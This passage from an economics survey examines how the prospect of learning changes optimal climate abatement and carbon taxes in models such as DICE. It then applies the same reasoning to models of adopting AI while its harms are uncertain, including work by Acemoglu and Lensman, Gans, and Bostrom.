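where V is the most welfare the government can expect from a given situation onwards and β discounts the future. V appears on both sides, so the computer starts with a guess. It solves the government's problem at 22,400 combinations of the six numbers, uses the answers to improve the guess, and repeats this until the guess stops changing. Next year's beliefs are part of next year's situation, so the government takes into account today that it will know more later.

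The beliefs change because temperature carries information. Next year's temperature is

T = χs + ξ + ε.

Here s is the climate sensitivity, χ is the strength of the greenhouse effect over one year, ξ collects everything that doesn't depend on s, and ε is random weather. The government knows χ and ξ, so it can turn each temperature into a measurement of the sensitivity:

(T − ξ)/χ = s + ε/χ.

Let σ² be the variance of its current belief and v the variance of the weather. Its new best guess is a weighted average of the old one and the measurement, and the measurement gets the weight

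w = χ²σ²/(χ²σ² + v).

The variance of its belief falls to (1 − w)σ².

Jensen and Traeger assume the government starts with a best guess of 3°C for climate sensitivity, with a variance of 3, and they estimate v at 0.042. With their parameters, χ is about 0.014 at the 2005 carbon level, ignoring other greenhouse gases. One year's measurement of the sensitivity then has a standard deviation of almost 15°C, so the government gives it a weight of only 1.4% and would need about 70 years to halve the variance. If the air held twice as much carbon dioxide as before industrialisation, the signal would be stronger and this would take about 14 years. The government can therefore learn faster by emitting more, unlike the government in Karp and Zhang's model.

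### Uncertainty matters more than learning

Jensen and Traeger slowed the learning by making the weather noisier. When the noise parameter v is 0.7, the government becomes only slightly more confident over a hundred years, so Jensen and Traeger treat this case as uncertainty without learning.

| Variance of the weather, v | Abatement if sensitivity is certain | Abatement if sensitivity is uncertain | Rise in carbon tax from uncertainty |
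|---|---|---|---|
| 0.042 (fastest learning) | 16.0% | 17.8% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 15.9% | 18.0% | 25% |
| 0.7 (almost no learning) | 15.5% | 17.7% | Almost 30% |

In the first row, uncertainty raises the tax from $10.90 to $13.20 per ton of carbon dioxide. Emissions fall by only about 2%, from 7.91 to 7.76 billion tons of carbon a year. The paper's introduction gives 15% as the fall in emissions, but its results and conclusion show that 15% is roughly the rise in abatement.

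Jensen and Traeger base their conclusion about speed on how little abatement under uncertainty differs between the rows. They also find no reason to emit more in order to learn faster. However, besides slowing learning, noisier weather makes people save more as a precaution and slightly lowers the best abatement even when the climate sensitivity is certain. Comparing each row with its own certainty case removes that effect, and the rise in the tax due to uncertainty then grows from 21% to almost 30% as learning stops. On this measure, expecting to learn lowers the tax by about 6% and abatement by 2% or 3%.

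This learning effect is small and in the same direction as Karp and Zhang's. Jensen and Traeger attribute the difference between their result and the 16–20% that Karp and Zhang reported to the earlier model's simpler equations. But Karp and Zhang's own formulas allow a fall of only a few percent, so the two models' results may not differ much.

The two irreversibilities can't explain the small effect here. Abatement costs in this version of DICE depend only on current abatement, so there is no sunk investment in abatement equipment. Emissions also stay well above their floor, because optimal abatement remains below half of emissions for the rest of the century in the paths that Jensen and Traeger plot.

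Their experiment covers a narrow range of learning speeds, and even the fastest is slow. Ten years of readings at the carbon level of 2005 would reduce the variance by only about 12%. The experiment therefore doesn't test what a government should do if it expects a breakthrough to settle the climate sensitivity within a few years.

### Why uncertainty raises the tax

The climate sensitivity, s, affects the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide in two ways. If s is high, the ton causes more warming, and it does so in a world that is already hotter, where each further tenth of a degree does more damage. In DICE, damage grows with the square of warming, so the harm from one more ton is roughly proportional to s². If a government is certain that s is 3, then s² is 9. If its estimate of s has a mean of 3 and a variance of 3, the average of s² is 3² + 3 = 12. Uncertainty therefore raises the expected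 harm by a third.

Jensen and Traeger (2021), in *Pricing Climate Risk*, derive a more general formula for this risk premium, the extra carbon price that uncertainty justifies. For the harm done in any one future year, the premium as a share of the price under certainty is approximately

X × Var(s)/(2 E[s]²).

X combines the curvature of damages, society's aversion to risk, and the interaction between them. In the simple case above, X is 2 and the premium is again one third. Their full model gives a premium of 26%, most of it from the curvature of damages. Random weather accounts for only 24 cents of a premium of $15.80 per ton of carbon, because a hot year is temporary, unlike a high climate sensitivity.

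### Two effects of the same news

Learning may not reduce this premium much, even though the premium is proportional to the variance and learning shrinks the variance. News also moves the government's best guess, so its future best guess is uncertain today. In *Structure, Shocks, and Speed* (2025), Jensen and Traeger show that these movements, which they call updating shocks, raise the premium.

Under the updating rule above, one measurement lowers the variance of the government's belief about the sensitivity by wσ². Seen from today, the government's new best guess after that measurement also has variance wσ². The uncertainty the government expects to lose about the sensitivity therefore equals its current uncertainty about what its best guess will be.

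Suppose research will lower the variance from 3 to 1. The new best guess then has a variance of 2, so let it be 1.59 or 4.41 with equal probability. The harm from a ton is proportional to the remaining variance plus the square of the best guess, which is 3.5 for the lower guess and 20.5 for the higher one. The average is 12, the same as without the research.

A modeller who let the variance shrink but left the best guess at 3 would instead get 9 + 1 = 10. The premium would appear to fall from 33% to 11%, and learning would seem to be a strong reason for a lower tax. Jensen and Traeger warn that similar-looking models of learning can produce very different risk premiums, and this is one way that can happen.

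Both of the offsetting effects come from learning rather than from irreversibility, so they would offset each other even in a model with no abatement capital and no emissions floor. If later policy ignores the news, they must cancel, because the possible future beliefs average out to today's belief. By contrast, sunk equipment and locked-in damage cancelled in the earlier example only if r happened to equal (1 − p)s.

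The cancellation is no longer exact when later governments respond to bad news by abating more, because the harm from a ton emitted today then rises by less than it otherwise would. Suppose the harm rises by only 9% when the average of s² rises by 10%. The research in the example then lowers the expected harm from a ton emitted today by about 2.5%. The same flattening lowered abatement in the illustration of Ulph and Ulph's result.

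*Pricing Climate Risk* gives some idea of how much the response by later governments lowers the premium in DICE. If governments kept emissions and investment at the levels that would be best under certainty, the premium would be about $19 per ton of carbon instead of $15.80, a difference of about 4% of the whole carbon price. When damage grows with the cube of warming, it would be $70.80 instead of $48.60, a difference of about 16% of the price. Part of each gap comes from approximations in the formula. But later governments can respond only to what they have learned, so the gaps are a rough guide to how much learning could matter, and they suggest that it matters more when damages rise steeply with warming.

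### Ruling out the worst warming

*Learning and Climate Feedbacks* (Kelly and Tan, 2013) finds the largest learning effect in this family of models. It gives more weight to very high climate sensitivities than Jensen and Traeger's bell curve does. The unknown in its model is a feedback parameter f, and doubling carbon dioxide causes warming of about 0.97/(1 − f)°C. Beliefs about f follow a bell curve centred on 0.65, which implies 2.76°C of warming. If f is 0.2 lower, warming is 1.8°C, but if it is 0.2 higher, warming is 6.4°C. Symmetric beliefs about f therefore produce lopsided beliefs about warming, with a long upper end that economists call a fat tail.

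Kelly and Tan solved the model with and without learning. Without learning, the government knows that it will never update its beliefs, so comparing the two solutions measures the effect of learning directly.

| | Initial emissions compared with certainty | Rise in carbon tax per ton |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty without learning | 38% lower | $22.94 |
| Uncertainty with learning | 19% lower | $8.84 |

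A government that expects to learn should emit about 30% more today than one that doesn't. This is strong evidence that anticipated learning sometimes matters. Even with learning, optimal emissions are well below the level that would be best under certainty, so learning weakens the case for early abatement but doesn't remove it.

The effect is large because the fat tail of climate sensitivity drives abatement in their model, and the government can soon rule that tail out. Estimating the sensitivity to within 5% takes about 80 years on average, but rejecting values more than 1.5°C above the best guess takes only 9 to 15 years, depending on how much confidence the government requires. If the true value is moderate, the temperatures it produces are evidence against the extreme values. A government that expects to rule out the worst cases within 15 years has less reason to pay for protection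 against them now.

How soon this happens depends on how fast the modelled planet warms. Temperature closes 35% of the gap to its long-run level every year in Kelly and Tan's main model, but only 3.2% in Jensen and Traeger's. With a faster response, the government can learn sooner how sensitive the planet is. Kelly and Tan also assume that the weather varies less, with a standard deviation of 0.11°C instead of about 0.20°C. Under their updating rule, the first year's reading removes roughly 40% of the variance of the government's belief about f, compared with 1.4% of the variance of its belief about sensitivity in Jensen and Traeger's model.

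Kelly and Tan checked their result by adding an ocean that absorbs heat slowly, which lengthened the time needed to reject the tail to 16–24 years. But they kept the emissions policy from the model without the ocean, so the check doesn't show how much of the learning effect remains. The government in their model is also uncertain about only one climate parameter. Jensen and Traeger cite work by Leach, who found that learning may practically stop when a second parameter is also unknown.

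The two models differ in the shape of the uncertainty and the speed of learning. Expecting to learn matters a lot when today's policy is driven mainly by a small chance of extreme warming and evidence will soon settle whether that chance is real, but it matters little when evidence will only gradually narrow an ordinary range of possible warming.

Since these papers appeared, the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, as Jensen and Traeger (2022) note in *Pricing an Unknown Climate*. A bell curve fitted to the new range has a variance of about 0.6 instead of 3. In the simple calculation above, that would cut the uncertainty premium from 33% to about 7%, leaving less for future learning to change. But much higher values still have substantial probability, and Kelly and Tan's result depends on them.

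Scientists also disagree about which probabilities to use. *Pricing an Unknown Climate* therefore models a government that dislikes unreliable probabilities more than ordinary risk. In the model, a moderately strong aversion of this kind hardly changes the best carbon tax.

### Other unknowns and newer methods

Lemoine and Rudik argued that better numerical methods would let models capture more realistically how information about the climate arrives. The difficulty is that adding variables quickly enlarges the grid on which a model is solved. A seventh variable with five possible values would increase Jensen and Traeger's grid from 22,400 points to 112,000. To keep the problem manageable, Jensen and Traeger replaced the ocean in DICE with fixed trends and used a bell curve for beliefs, although they acknowledged that lopsided distributions fit the evidence better. Scheidegger's *Deep Learning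 for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes neural networks that don't need such a grid and applies them to a version of DICE in which the government learns about climate sensitivity.

Scheidegger also sets an exercise that shows why it matters what is unknown. A government believes climate sensitivity is equally likely to be anywhere between 2°C and 5°C. It can either abate now or wait for a measurement and then abate. Abatement costs grow with the square of the amount abated, and each unit's benefit is proportional to the sensitivity. Waiting lets the government match its effort to the measurement but makes abatement more expensive.

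Working through the exercise for a perfect measurement, and assuming that full abatement is never worthwhile, the government should wait only if

cost of abating later / cost of abating now < E[s²]/E[s]².

For this range of sensitivities, the right-hand side is 13/12.25, or about 1.06, so even a perfect measurement is worth waiting for only if the delay raises costs by less than about 6%.

The answer would be different for a quantity that is more uncertain relative to its average. If the benefit of abatement were equally likely to be zero or twice its average, the ratio would be 2, and waiting would be worthwhile unless it doubled the cost. Economists' estimates of climate damages, such as those in the survey that Karp and Zhang used, are spread much more widely than estimates of the sensitivity. Learning about damages, which Rudik studied in his 2020 model, could therefore affect the timing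 of abatement more. The government in Rudik's model also has to allow for the possibility that its damage function has the wrong form, which makes new data on damages harder to interpret.

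## Fixed temperature limits and slow-to-build abatement capital

The models so far balance the cost of abatement against the damage it avoids. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments instead set a temperature limit, agreeing to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to aim for 1.5°C. A planner who takes such a limit as given looks only for the cheapest way to stay within it, an approach economists call cost-effectiveness analysis.

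Webster, Jakobovits and Norton (2008), in *Learning about climate change and implications for near-term policy*, applied both criteria, cost-benefit analysis and a temperature limit, to a version of DICE with uncertainty and different rates of learning. The effect of learning depended strongly on which criterion the government used. Lorenz's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty & Learning in Global Climate Analysis* (2011), lists their paper among the cost-benefit studies that found only very small changes in near-term policy, so the larger effect must come from the temperature limit. The limit was also demanding because the government had to meet it with certainty, which for 2°C required a carbon tax of more than $250 per ton from 2040 onwards.

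### A budget that two periods share

Warming depends roughly on the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. A temperature limit therefore implies a carbon budget, the amount people can still emit before crossing the limit. Nobody knows the budget exactly, because the climate sensitivity is uncertain.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this changes the learning effect. Without policy, emissions are 12 units in each of two periods, and abatement in each period costs the square of the amount abated. The total emissions budget is equally likely to be 9 or 19 units, so the government has to abate either 15 or 5 units in total.

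If the planner will never learn which budget applies, it must plan for the tight one, and it abates 7.5 in each period. If it will learn before the second period, it abates 5 today, a third less, and then 10 if the budget is tight or nothing if it is loose.

Under a budget, each unit emitted today reduces what the government can emit later by one full unit. In the earlier illustration of Ulph and Ulph's result, with damages of average severity 0.1, an extra unit today lowered the best later emissions by only 0.09 units. A fixed temperature limit is the extreme case of a steep damage curve, and it creates the kind of strong link between periods that Webster found missing from most models.

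The link is the same whatever the budget turns out to be, so it can't produce the learning effect by itself. The effect also depends on the limit, which forces a government that never learns to plan for the worst case, while one that learns can abate less later if the budget turns out to be larger. If the government that never learns could plan for the average budget of 14, it would also abate 5 today, and the learning effect would be zero.

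Lorenz's cost-benefit results also show that links between early and later abatement aren't enough to make anticipated learning matter much. He and his co-authors used MIND, an integrated assessment model in which research and experience make later abatement cheaper and several kinds of capital carry over from year to year. Learning about both climate sensitivity and damages by 2030 more than quadrupled the benefit of climate policy. But adjusting policy before the information arrived contributed almost none of this gain, and less than 2% of the value of information in every case with smoothly rising damages.

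### Equipment that is slow to build

In the example, the government can double its abatement from one period to the next at no extra cost. Real economies run short of skilled workers, factories and building permits. Economists represent this with adjustment costs, which rise with the speed of construction as well as the amount. In Campiglio, Dietz and Venmans (2026), in *Optimal climate policy as if the transition matters*, the cost of investing an amount I in a sector with capital K includes an extra term

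χ × I²/K,

where χ measures how hard it is to expand quickly. Building twice as fast makes this term four times as large. A sector with a tenth of the capital pays ten times as much for the same investment, which matters for clean energy because it starts small.

Bauer, McIsaac and Hallegatte (2024), in *How Delayed Learning about Climate Uncertainty Impacts Decarbonization Investment Strategies*, combined adjustment costs with an unknown carbon budget. In their model, a government must respect a Paris temperature limit but learns the budget only at a set date. According to Bauer's (2024) guide to the code, they took the budget's uncertainty from climate research and each sector's abatement costs from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and used equipment's typical lifetime to set how fast it wears out.

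Uncertainty about the budget makes the policy more expensive, especially when there are adjustment costs, and moves investment earlier than if the government knew the budget. Both effects are larger the later the government learns the budget. Investment in a sector often rises to a peak and then falls when the budget is known, but tends to start high and decline when learning comes late.

Bauer and colleagues, who published a later version in 2025 as *Decarbonization Investment Strategies in an Uncertain Climate*, find the largest changes in heavy industry and agriculture, where investment is expensive and yearly emissions are high. This is plausibly because the government could leave these sectors until late if the carbon budget were generous, but would have to rebuild them quickly if it were tight.

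They trace all of these effects to the carbon price. Somebody must later abate each ton emitted today, so today's price should equal the average of the possible later prices, discounted to the present. In the example above, abating one more unit costs 20 after bad news and nothing after good news, so the government abates today until one more unit costs 10. When learning comes late, a tight budget leaves little time to respond, and the price after bad news can be enormous. A one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 price adds $100 to today's price before discounting, even if the price is low in every other case.

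### Early and late learning in numbers

Adding durable equipment to the example reproduces this pattern. Each unit of equipment the government builds today cuts emissions by one unit in both periods, and each unit it builds later cuts them by one unit in the second period only. The cost of building in each period is the square of the amount built, so building a lot at once is expensive. Nobody can resell the equipment. The budgets are the same as before.

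| When the government learns the budget | Equipment built today | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before building anything | 2 or 6 (average 4) | 25 |
| Between the two periods | 5 | 37.5 |
| Never | 6 | 45 |

Delay makes the policy more expensive and moves construction earlier, as Bauer and colleagues found. In the table, a government that will learn the budget between the periods builds more than the average of 4 it would build if it already knew the budget, but less than the 6 it would build if it never expected to know. The second difference is the learning effect, which still favours less abatement today.

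The same distinction applies to the finding that late learning brings investment forward. This finding implies that a government that expects to learn the budget soon should invest less at first than one that expects to learn it late, not that the prospect of research is a reason to build more.

Learning may well come late. Webster and colleagues calculated how quickly temperature records would reveal the climate sensitivity, and found that learning takes longer if the rate at which the ocean absorbs heat is also unknown. Other observations, such as sea level rise, can make up for some of this delay.

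How hard it is to build later changes both the amount the government builds today and the learning effect. Suppose the same amount of construction costs more or less in the second period than it does now:

| Cost of building later, compared with now | Built today, no learning | Built today, learning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 5.0 | 3.75 | −25% |
| The same | 6.0 | 5.0 | −17% |
| Twice | 6.7 | 6.0 | −10% |
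| Five times | 7.1 | 6.8 | −5% |

The harder it is to catch up later, the more abatement capital the government builds now, whether or not it expects to learn. The gap between the two cases also narrows, because a government that will struggle to respond to bad news has to prepare for it in advance, much as a government that won't learn does.

### Why slow capital and sunk capital pull in different directions

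After good news, a government can be left with abatement capital that it doesn't need and can't resell. In the second row of the table, the government that expects to learn builds 5 units, enough to cut 10 units of emissions over the two periods, but then finds it needs to cut only 5. Because capital is also slow to build, a government that gets bad news will wish it had started sooner. A wind farm can be both impossible to resell and slow to build, so a model that includes only its sunk cost will overstate the case for waiting.

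In the example, slow construction only weakens the case for waiting, but it can also make the prospect of learning a reason to spend more today. Take the carbon-free power plant from the first section, worth 24 if damages prove severe and nothing if they prove mild, with even odds. Suppose the government can't order it for another ten years, and too few people know how to build one. The plant will then cost 22, or 12 if the government spends 3 on training today.

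Without learning, the plant is worth 12 on average, so building it gains nothing even at the lower cost, and the training would waste money. With learning, the government builds only after bad news. Its expected gain is ½ × (24 − 12) − 3 = 3 with the training and ½ × (24 − 22) = 1 without it, so it should pay for the training.

Spending on the training is as irrecoverable as spending on a power plant. But the training makes later abatement cheaper, as does the low-carbon research that Karp and Zhang's model leaves out, whereas equipment installed early mostly replaces equipment that would have been installed later.

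Much of the case for building abatement capital early does not depend on learning. *Capital Adjustment Costs and Stranded Assets in an Optimal Energy Transition* (2025) takes the carbon budget as given and still finds that clean investment should come early. Meeting an ambitious climate goal forces owners to retire capital worth 1.5% of GDP before it wears out, or more than 7% if governments start a decade later.

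Campiglio and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about timing without imposing a temperature limit. In their cost-benefit model, emissions halve in the first ten years, mainly because a small group of very dirty plants produces a large share of emissions and costs little to close. After that, the main obstacle is how fast clean energy can expand, not the loss from closing fossil-fuel plants. That loss is separate from sunk abatement capital, which concerns clean equipment.

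### Thresholds and the timing of news

A temperature threshold in the climate itself can have a similar effect to an imposed limit. Lorenz and his co-authors added to MIND a known temperature beyond which damage might jump permanently, for example because an ocean current shuts down. The jump would be either large or zero, and the government would learn which at a set date. If the news came early, the government could wait for it and still stay below the threshold. If it came very late, staying below the threshold until then would cost too much, so the government crossed it. The prospect of learning justified much deeper cuts beforehand only if the news came between these extremes, in a window of at most a decade, when those cuts kept open the option of never crossing. Within that window, acting in anticipation could account for about 95% of the value of information.

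The government here would have crossed the threshold if it had not expected to learn more, so the learning effect favours abatement. When Lorenz and his co-authors limited how fast emissions could change each year, the window moved closer to the present and became wider. But when emissions could change by less than 1% a year, anticipating learning had no value, because the government couldn't avoid the threshold whatever it learned.

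Slow adjustment therefore makes learning more important only up to a point. If adjustment is too costly, a government will hardly change course after news, so it has little reason to plan around it. Campiglio and colleagues' model may be near this extreme. Once they add random shocks to the economy and the climate, the best path of emissions barely changes, partly because adjustment is so costly.

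### Whether the limit assumes the answer

A fixed limit implies that the first ton over the budget is infinitely harmful and that every ton below it is harmless. Cost-benefit models are meant to estimate how harmful those tons are, so an economist can object that the large learning effect comes from assuming the harm instead of estimating it.

The equipment example supports the objection, because its learning effect comes entirely from the rigid limit. Suppose the government may exceed the budget, but each excess unit does 8 units of damage. It should then build 4 units today whether or not it expects to learn. If each excess unit does 10 units of damage, it should build 5 in either case. Expecting to learn changes the choice only when the damage is above 10, and the effect reaches its full size, 5 units compared with 6, at 12.

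Softening the temperature limit may change early policy less in larger models. The IPCC (2007) describes a study by Ambrosi and colleagues that put a price on interfering with the climate and allowed warming to overshoot the target. These changes greatly reduced the peak cost of abatement but did not drastically change abatement in the first period.

In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) defend strict policy without assuming a temperature limit. They built 100 combinations of published assumptions about the economy, the climate, abatement costs and damages, found the best policy for each, and tested every policy against all 100. On average, emitting about 500 billion tons of carbon too much caused about four times as much regret as emitting that much too little. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret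 ended net emissions by 2050 and kept peak warming to 2.2°C on average.

That is close to what a 2°C limit would require, but the result depends on how the government treats regret. When Rennels and colleagues gave every combination equal probability and maximised average welfare, full decarbonisation came nearly thirty years later. Their policies also stay fixed as evidence accumulates, so the results support early cuts under uncertainty but don't measure the effect of learning.

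Lorenz and his co-authors raise a different problem, which is that a fixed limit can make information harmful. No government can be certain of staying below 2°C, so suppose one accepts a 50% risk of crossing that limit. Climate sensitivity is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4°C, and staying below the limit costs, say, 1, 4 or 9 respectively. Without learning more, the government can prepare for a sensitivity of 3°C, pay 4 and accept a one-in-three risk of crossing. If it learns the true value first, it must stay below the limit in every case and pays 4.67 on average, so it would be better off not learning.

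They conclude that governments should adjust their targets as they learn, and they propose minimising a weighted sum of abatement costs and the probability of crossing the limit. Choosing the weight requires a judgement about how bad crossing the limit would be, which the fixed limit had avoided.

In the model used by Bauer and colleagues, early investment is worthwhile because discovering late that the carbon budget is tiny would send the carbon price very high. Their findings apply less to a government that would relax its temperature limit rather than accept such a price, because it has less reason to build early.

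## Economic models of adopting AI while its harms are still being learned

Most climate models assume that evidence about warming arrives whatever the government does. Economists who study AI disagree about whether the same is true of AI's harms. Some harms may become apparent only once many people use the technology, in which case delaying adoption would also delay the evidence. In the economic models of AI closest to the climate models, the assumption about whether evidence depends on adoption largely determines whether the prospect of learning favours slower or faster adoption.

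### Evidence that comes with time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one, such as generative AI. A social planner, an imaginary decision maker who counts everyone's gains and losses, chooses for each sector. The new technology improves faster, but there is a probability μ that it will eventually turn out to have very harmful uses, an event called a disaster. From then on, each sector still using it suffers yearly damage of D times its output. The planner would want those sectors to switch back to the old technology, but each has a probability η of being unable to.

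If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ a year, so every year without one is good news. The planner's belief falls according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ),

however many sectors have adopted. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widespread.

Let Q_N and Q_O be a sector's output with the new and old technology, g_N and g_O their growth rates, and ρ the discount rate. When sectors differ only in D, and D is at least 1, the planner should use the new technology in a sector if

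Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is this year's gain. On the right, μλη is the annual chance that a disaster occurs and traps the sector, and the bracket is the loss from being trapped forever, which consists of the old technology's forgone output and the new one's net harm.

In their numerical example, the two technologies start out equally good, μ is 20%, λ is 5%, η is one half, and D ranges from 1 to 5. The discount rate is 4%, and the old technology improves by 2% a year. Solving the condition over time gives these dates:

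| | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sector adopts | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Half of sectors have adopted | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| All sectors have adopted | Year 43 | Year 59 |

A faster-improving technology should therefore start spreading earlier but take longer to reach every sector. The delay arises because damage grows with the technology. At 3.8% growth and a 4% discount rate, each unit of yearly net harm in a trapped sector has a present value of 500, compared with about 71 at 2.6% growth. This result assumes that nobody ever finds a way to reduce the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that faster adoption could be optimal if regulation can prevent misuse.

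They have no comparison case in which the planner never learns, so we can't tell how much of the slow adoption in their example is due to learning. Varying λ doesn't isolate the effect either, because a higher λ makes the planner learn faster but also brings any disaster closer.

The model can still be used to compare a planner who could never tell whether a disaster had happened with one who will notice. In this example, a sector's new technology is already twice as good as the old one and improves by 2.6% a year, D is 2.2, and the other numbers are as before. For the planner who could never tell, the gain from the new technology is at least half its output, and the expected damage is at most 0.2 × 2.2 = 0.44 of its output. That planner would adopt at once and never want to leave, so the risk of being trapped would not matter. The planner who will notice a disaster would want to leave after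 one, so the same risk counts against adopting. It comes to 0.55 of output, which is more than the gain of 0.5, so this planner should wait about two years. The same reasoning applies to the wild valley, with development in place of adoption.

The prospect of seeing a disaster and being unable to respond delays adoption here. The reassurance the planner expects from quiet years does not contribute to the delay, because sectors can switch freely until a disaster strikes and only the current μ appears in the condition. Once that reassurance arrives, however, it speeds adoption considerably. At the lower growth rate, the planner adopts AI in a sector with D = 3 in year 35, but would wait 246 years if μ stayed at 20%. A planner who could never observe a disaster would never adopt AI in the sector with D = 5, while one who can observe a disaster adopts it there in year 43. The prospect of learning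 can therefore slow early adoption and still lead to more adoption in the end.

### Evidence that comes only from use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) compares adoption with and without learning. A planner chooses how much AI society uses in each of two periods, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as possible). Each unit of use brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner believes that AI is harmful with probability μ. If it is, the planner discovers this before the second period with probability x₁, the level of use in the first, so there is no evidence without use. Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", in which researchers detect the harm with a probability, here called s, that doesn't depend on how much AI is used.

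For a planner who would adopt fully in the second period unless bad news arrived, the information is worth the chance of discovering harm, times the amount of use the planner can still prevent, times the saving per unit, d − b:

| Value of information in the second period | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence comes from use | μ × x₁ × (d − b) | μ × x₁ × (1 − x₁) × (d − b) |
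| Evidence comes from the laboratory | μ × s × (d − b) | μ × s × (1 − x₁) × (d − b) |

The learning effect depends on how these values change with x₁. In the bottom left cell they don't change, so by Webster's proposition the learning effect is zero. In the bottom right cell the value falls as x₁ rises, because units already in use can't be recalled, so learning favours delay. This case is the closest to Acemoglu and Lensman's.

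In the top left cell, more use means more evidence and costs no flexibility, so learning favours adoption. Suppose the planner is pessimistic, meaning that μd exceeds b and adoption loses money on average. Without learning, the planner never adopts. With it, full adoption in the first period reveals the truth, and the planner continues only if AI is safe. Writing β for the weight on the second period, this is worthwhile if

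b − μd + β(1 − μ)b > 0, or μ < (1 + β)b/(d + βb).

When evidence comes from use and adoption is irreversible, the two forces meet. No use yields no evidence, while full use leaves nothing to prevent, so the information is worth most when x₁ is one half. The best first-period level, if the planner adopts at all, is

x₁ = ½ + (b − μd)/(2βμ(d − b)),

up to a maximum of 1. Learning thus makes an optimistic planner more cautious, and it can persuade a mildly pessimistic one to start.

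The table gives the best first-period level when b = 1, d = 3, β = 0.9 and s = 0.8.

| Probability that AI is harmful | No learning | From use, reversible | From use, irreversible | Laboratory, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 30% | 1 | 1 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 35% | 0 | 1 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 45% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These figures come from re-solving the model, because some formulas in the January 2024 draft contain errors. One incorrect formula implies that the planner should start irreversible adoption at any probability up to 42%, but above about 37.5% it is better not to adopt at all.

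The effects in the table are large compared with those in most climate models, partly because costs and benefits are proportional to use. A small change in belief can therefore move the best choice from no adoption to full adoption. Gans says that learning accelerates reversible adoption for both optimists and pessimists, but he defines acceleration as a higher marginal value of early use. Because of the same proportionality, optimists in this model already adopt fully, so learning changes only pessimists' choices.

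Spending that reduces d also reduces the value of information in every cell. Gans concludes that a planner who invests more in limiting harm has less need to adopt faster, or to wait, in order to learn how to avoid it.

### How much use can reveal

The case for faster adoption depends on whether AI's harms stay hidden until people use it widely. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without deployment. These harms depend on how millions of people change their behaviour, which no laboratory can reproduce. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work better when the process being tested works the same way outside the laboratory, as with many physical products.

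Even when harms can be discovered only through real use, limited use may be enough. Gans assumes that the chance of discovering harm rises in proportion to adoption, so using AI in a tenth of the economy reveals the harm only a tenth of the time. If a trial that small revealed it nine times out of ten, most of the reason for rapid adoption would disappear. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a regulator who is uncertain how harmful AI is and can require tests before release. By Gans's account, these tests can be as small as the regulator likes. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) similarly models a firm that can run a pilot project, deploy fully or wait. The pilot is better than waiting only if the firm learns enough that will still apply to later systems to justify the pilot's cost. But the model concerns one firm's profits, so it offers little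 guidance on when society should adopt AI.

Gans also assumes that the planner survives any mistake and can respond to it. This assumption suits the harms he has in mind, which he compares to those of earlier information technology, but it suits catastrophes less well. Suppose the possible damage is 100 times the benefit. Without learning, the planner should adopt if the probability of harm is below 1%. If adoption is reversible, learning through use raises this limit to about 1.9%, and can at most double it however large the damage. If adoption is irreversible, full adoption in the first period is best only if the probability is below about 0.5%. If the harm would destroy society's ability to respond, discovering it through use has no value.

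In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two ways of learning. A firm chooses how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad for society, and it can never scale back down. Evidence accumulates both as time passes and as the technology grows, and some side effects may appear only after enough time and enough growth. The firm is more eager to scale up than society is, because it ignores some of the harm or captures an outsized share of the gains, and it may know more than the regulator.

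Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator can secure the best worst-case result by capping the technology's scale in each period and revising the cap as evidence comes in. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself. A firm does no damage by staying below the cap, since it gives up current gains to keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives. The theorem doesn't establish whether that path is faster or slower than the one a regulator would choose if it expected no evidence, because they don't solve that case. The cap is a way to manage learning, and it would be just as valid if the best path were fast.

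### Waiting for news and waiting for safer systems

Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that delay can also allow time to make a technology safer. This is a reason to wait even if nobody learns anything about how dangerous the technology is, so it must be distinguished from the effect of learning. Much of the formal work on advanced AI is about such safety improvements. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, models a race in which every extra month of safety research makes deployment safer. The paper calls this learning, but the improvement is certain, and the model omits the value of the option to wait, which the paper leaves to later research.

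*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) mostly works in the same way. In the model, superintelligence could kill everyone or greatly extend people's lives. The chance of disaster falls on a known schedule as safety work continues, but people keep dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. Bostrom finds that, if only the interests of people alive today count, it is often best to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before launching.

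One part of the paper does compare decisions with and without new information. When the system first becomes available, the decision maker thinks the probability of catastrophe could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. The system is tested each time safety work reduces the risk by a fifth, and it fails the test with a probability equal to its current risk. Bostrom compares the best policy with these tests to the best launch date for someone with the same initial beliefs and no tests. Testing makes people better off on average, in some scenarios by shortening the expected wait and in others by lowering the risk at launch.

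That comparison mixes today's decision with later responses to the test results. Because a launch can't be undone, free tests can change today's decision from "launch now" to "wait", as research on the plant did for the planner of the wild valley. They never change it from "wait" to "launch now", even when they bring the expected launch date forward.

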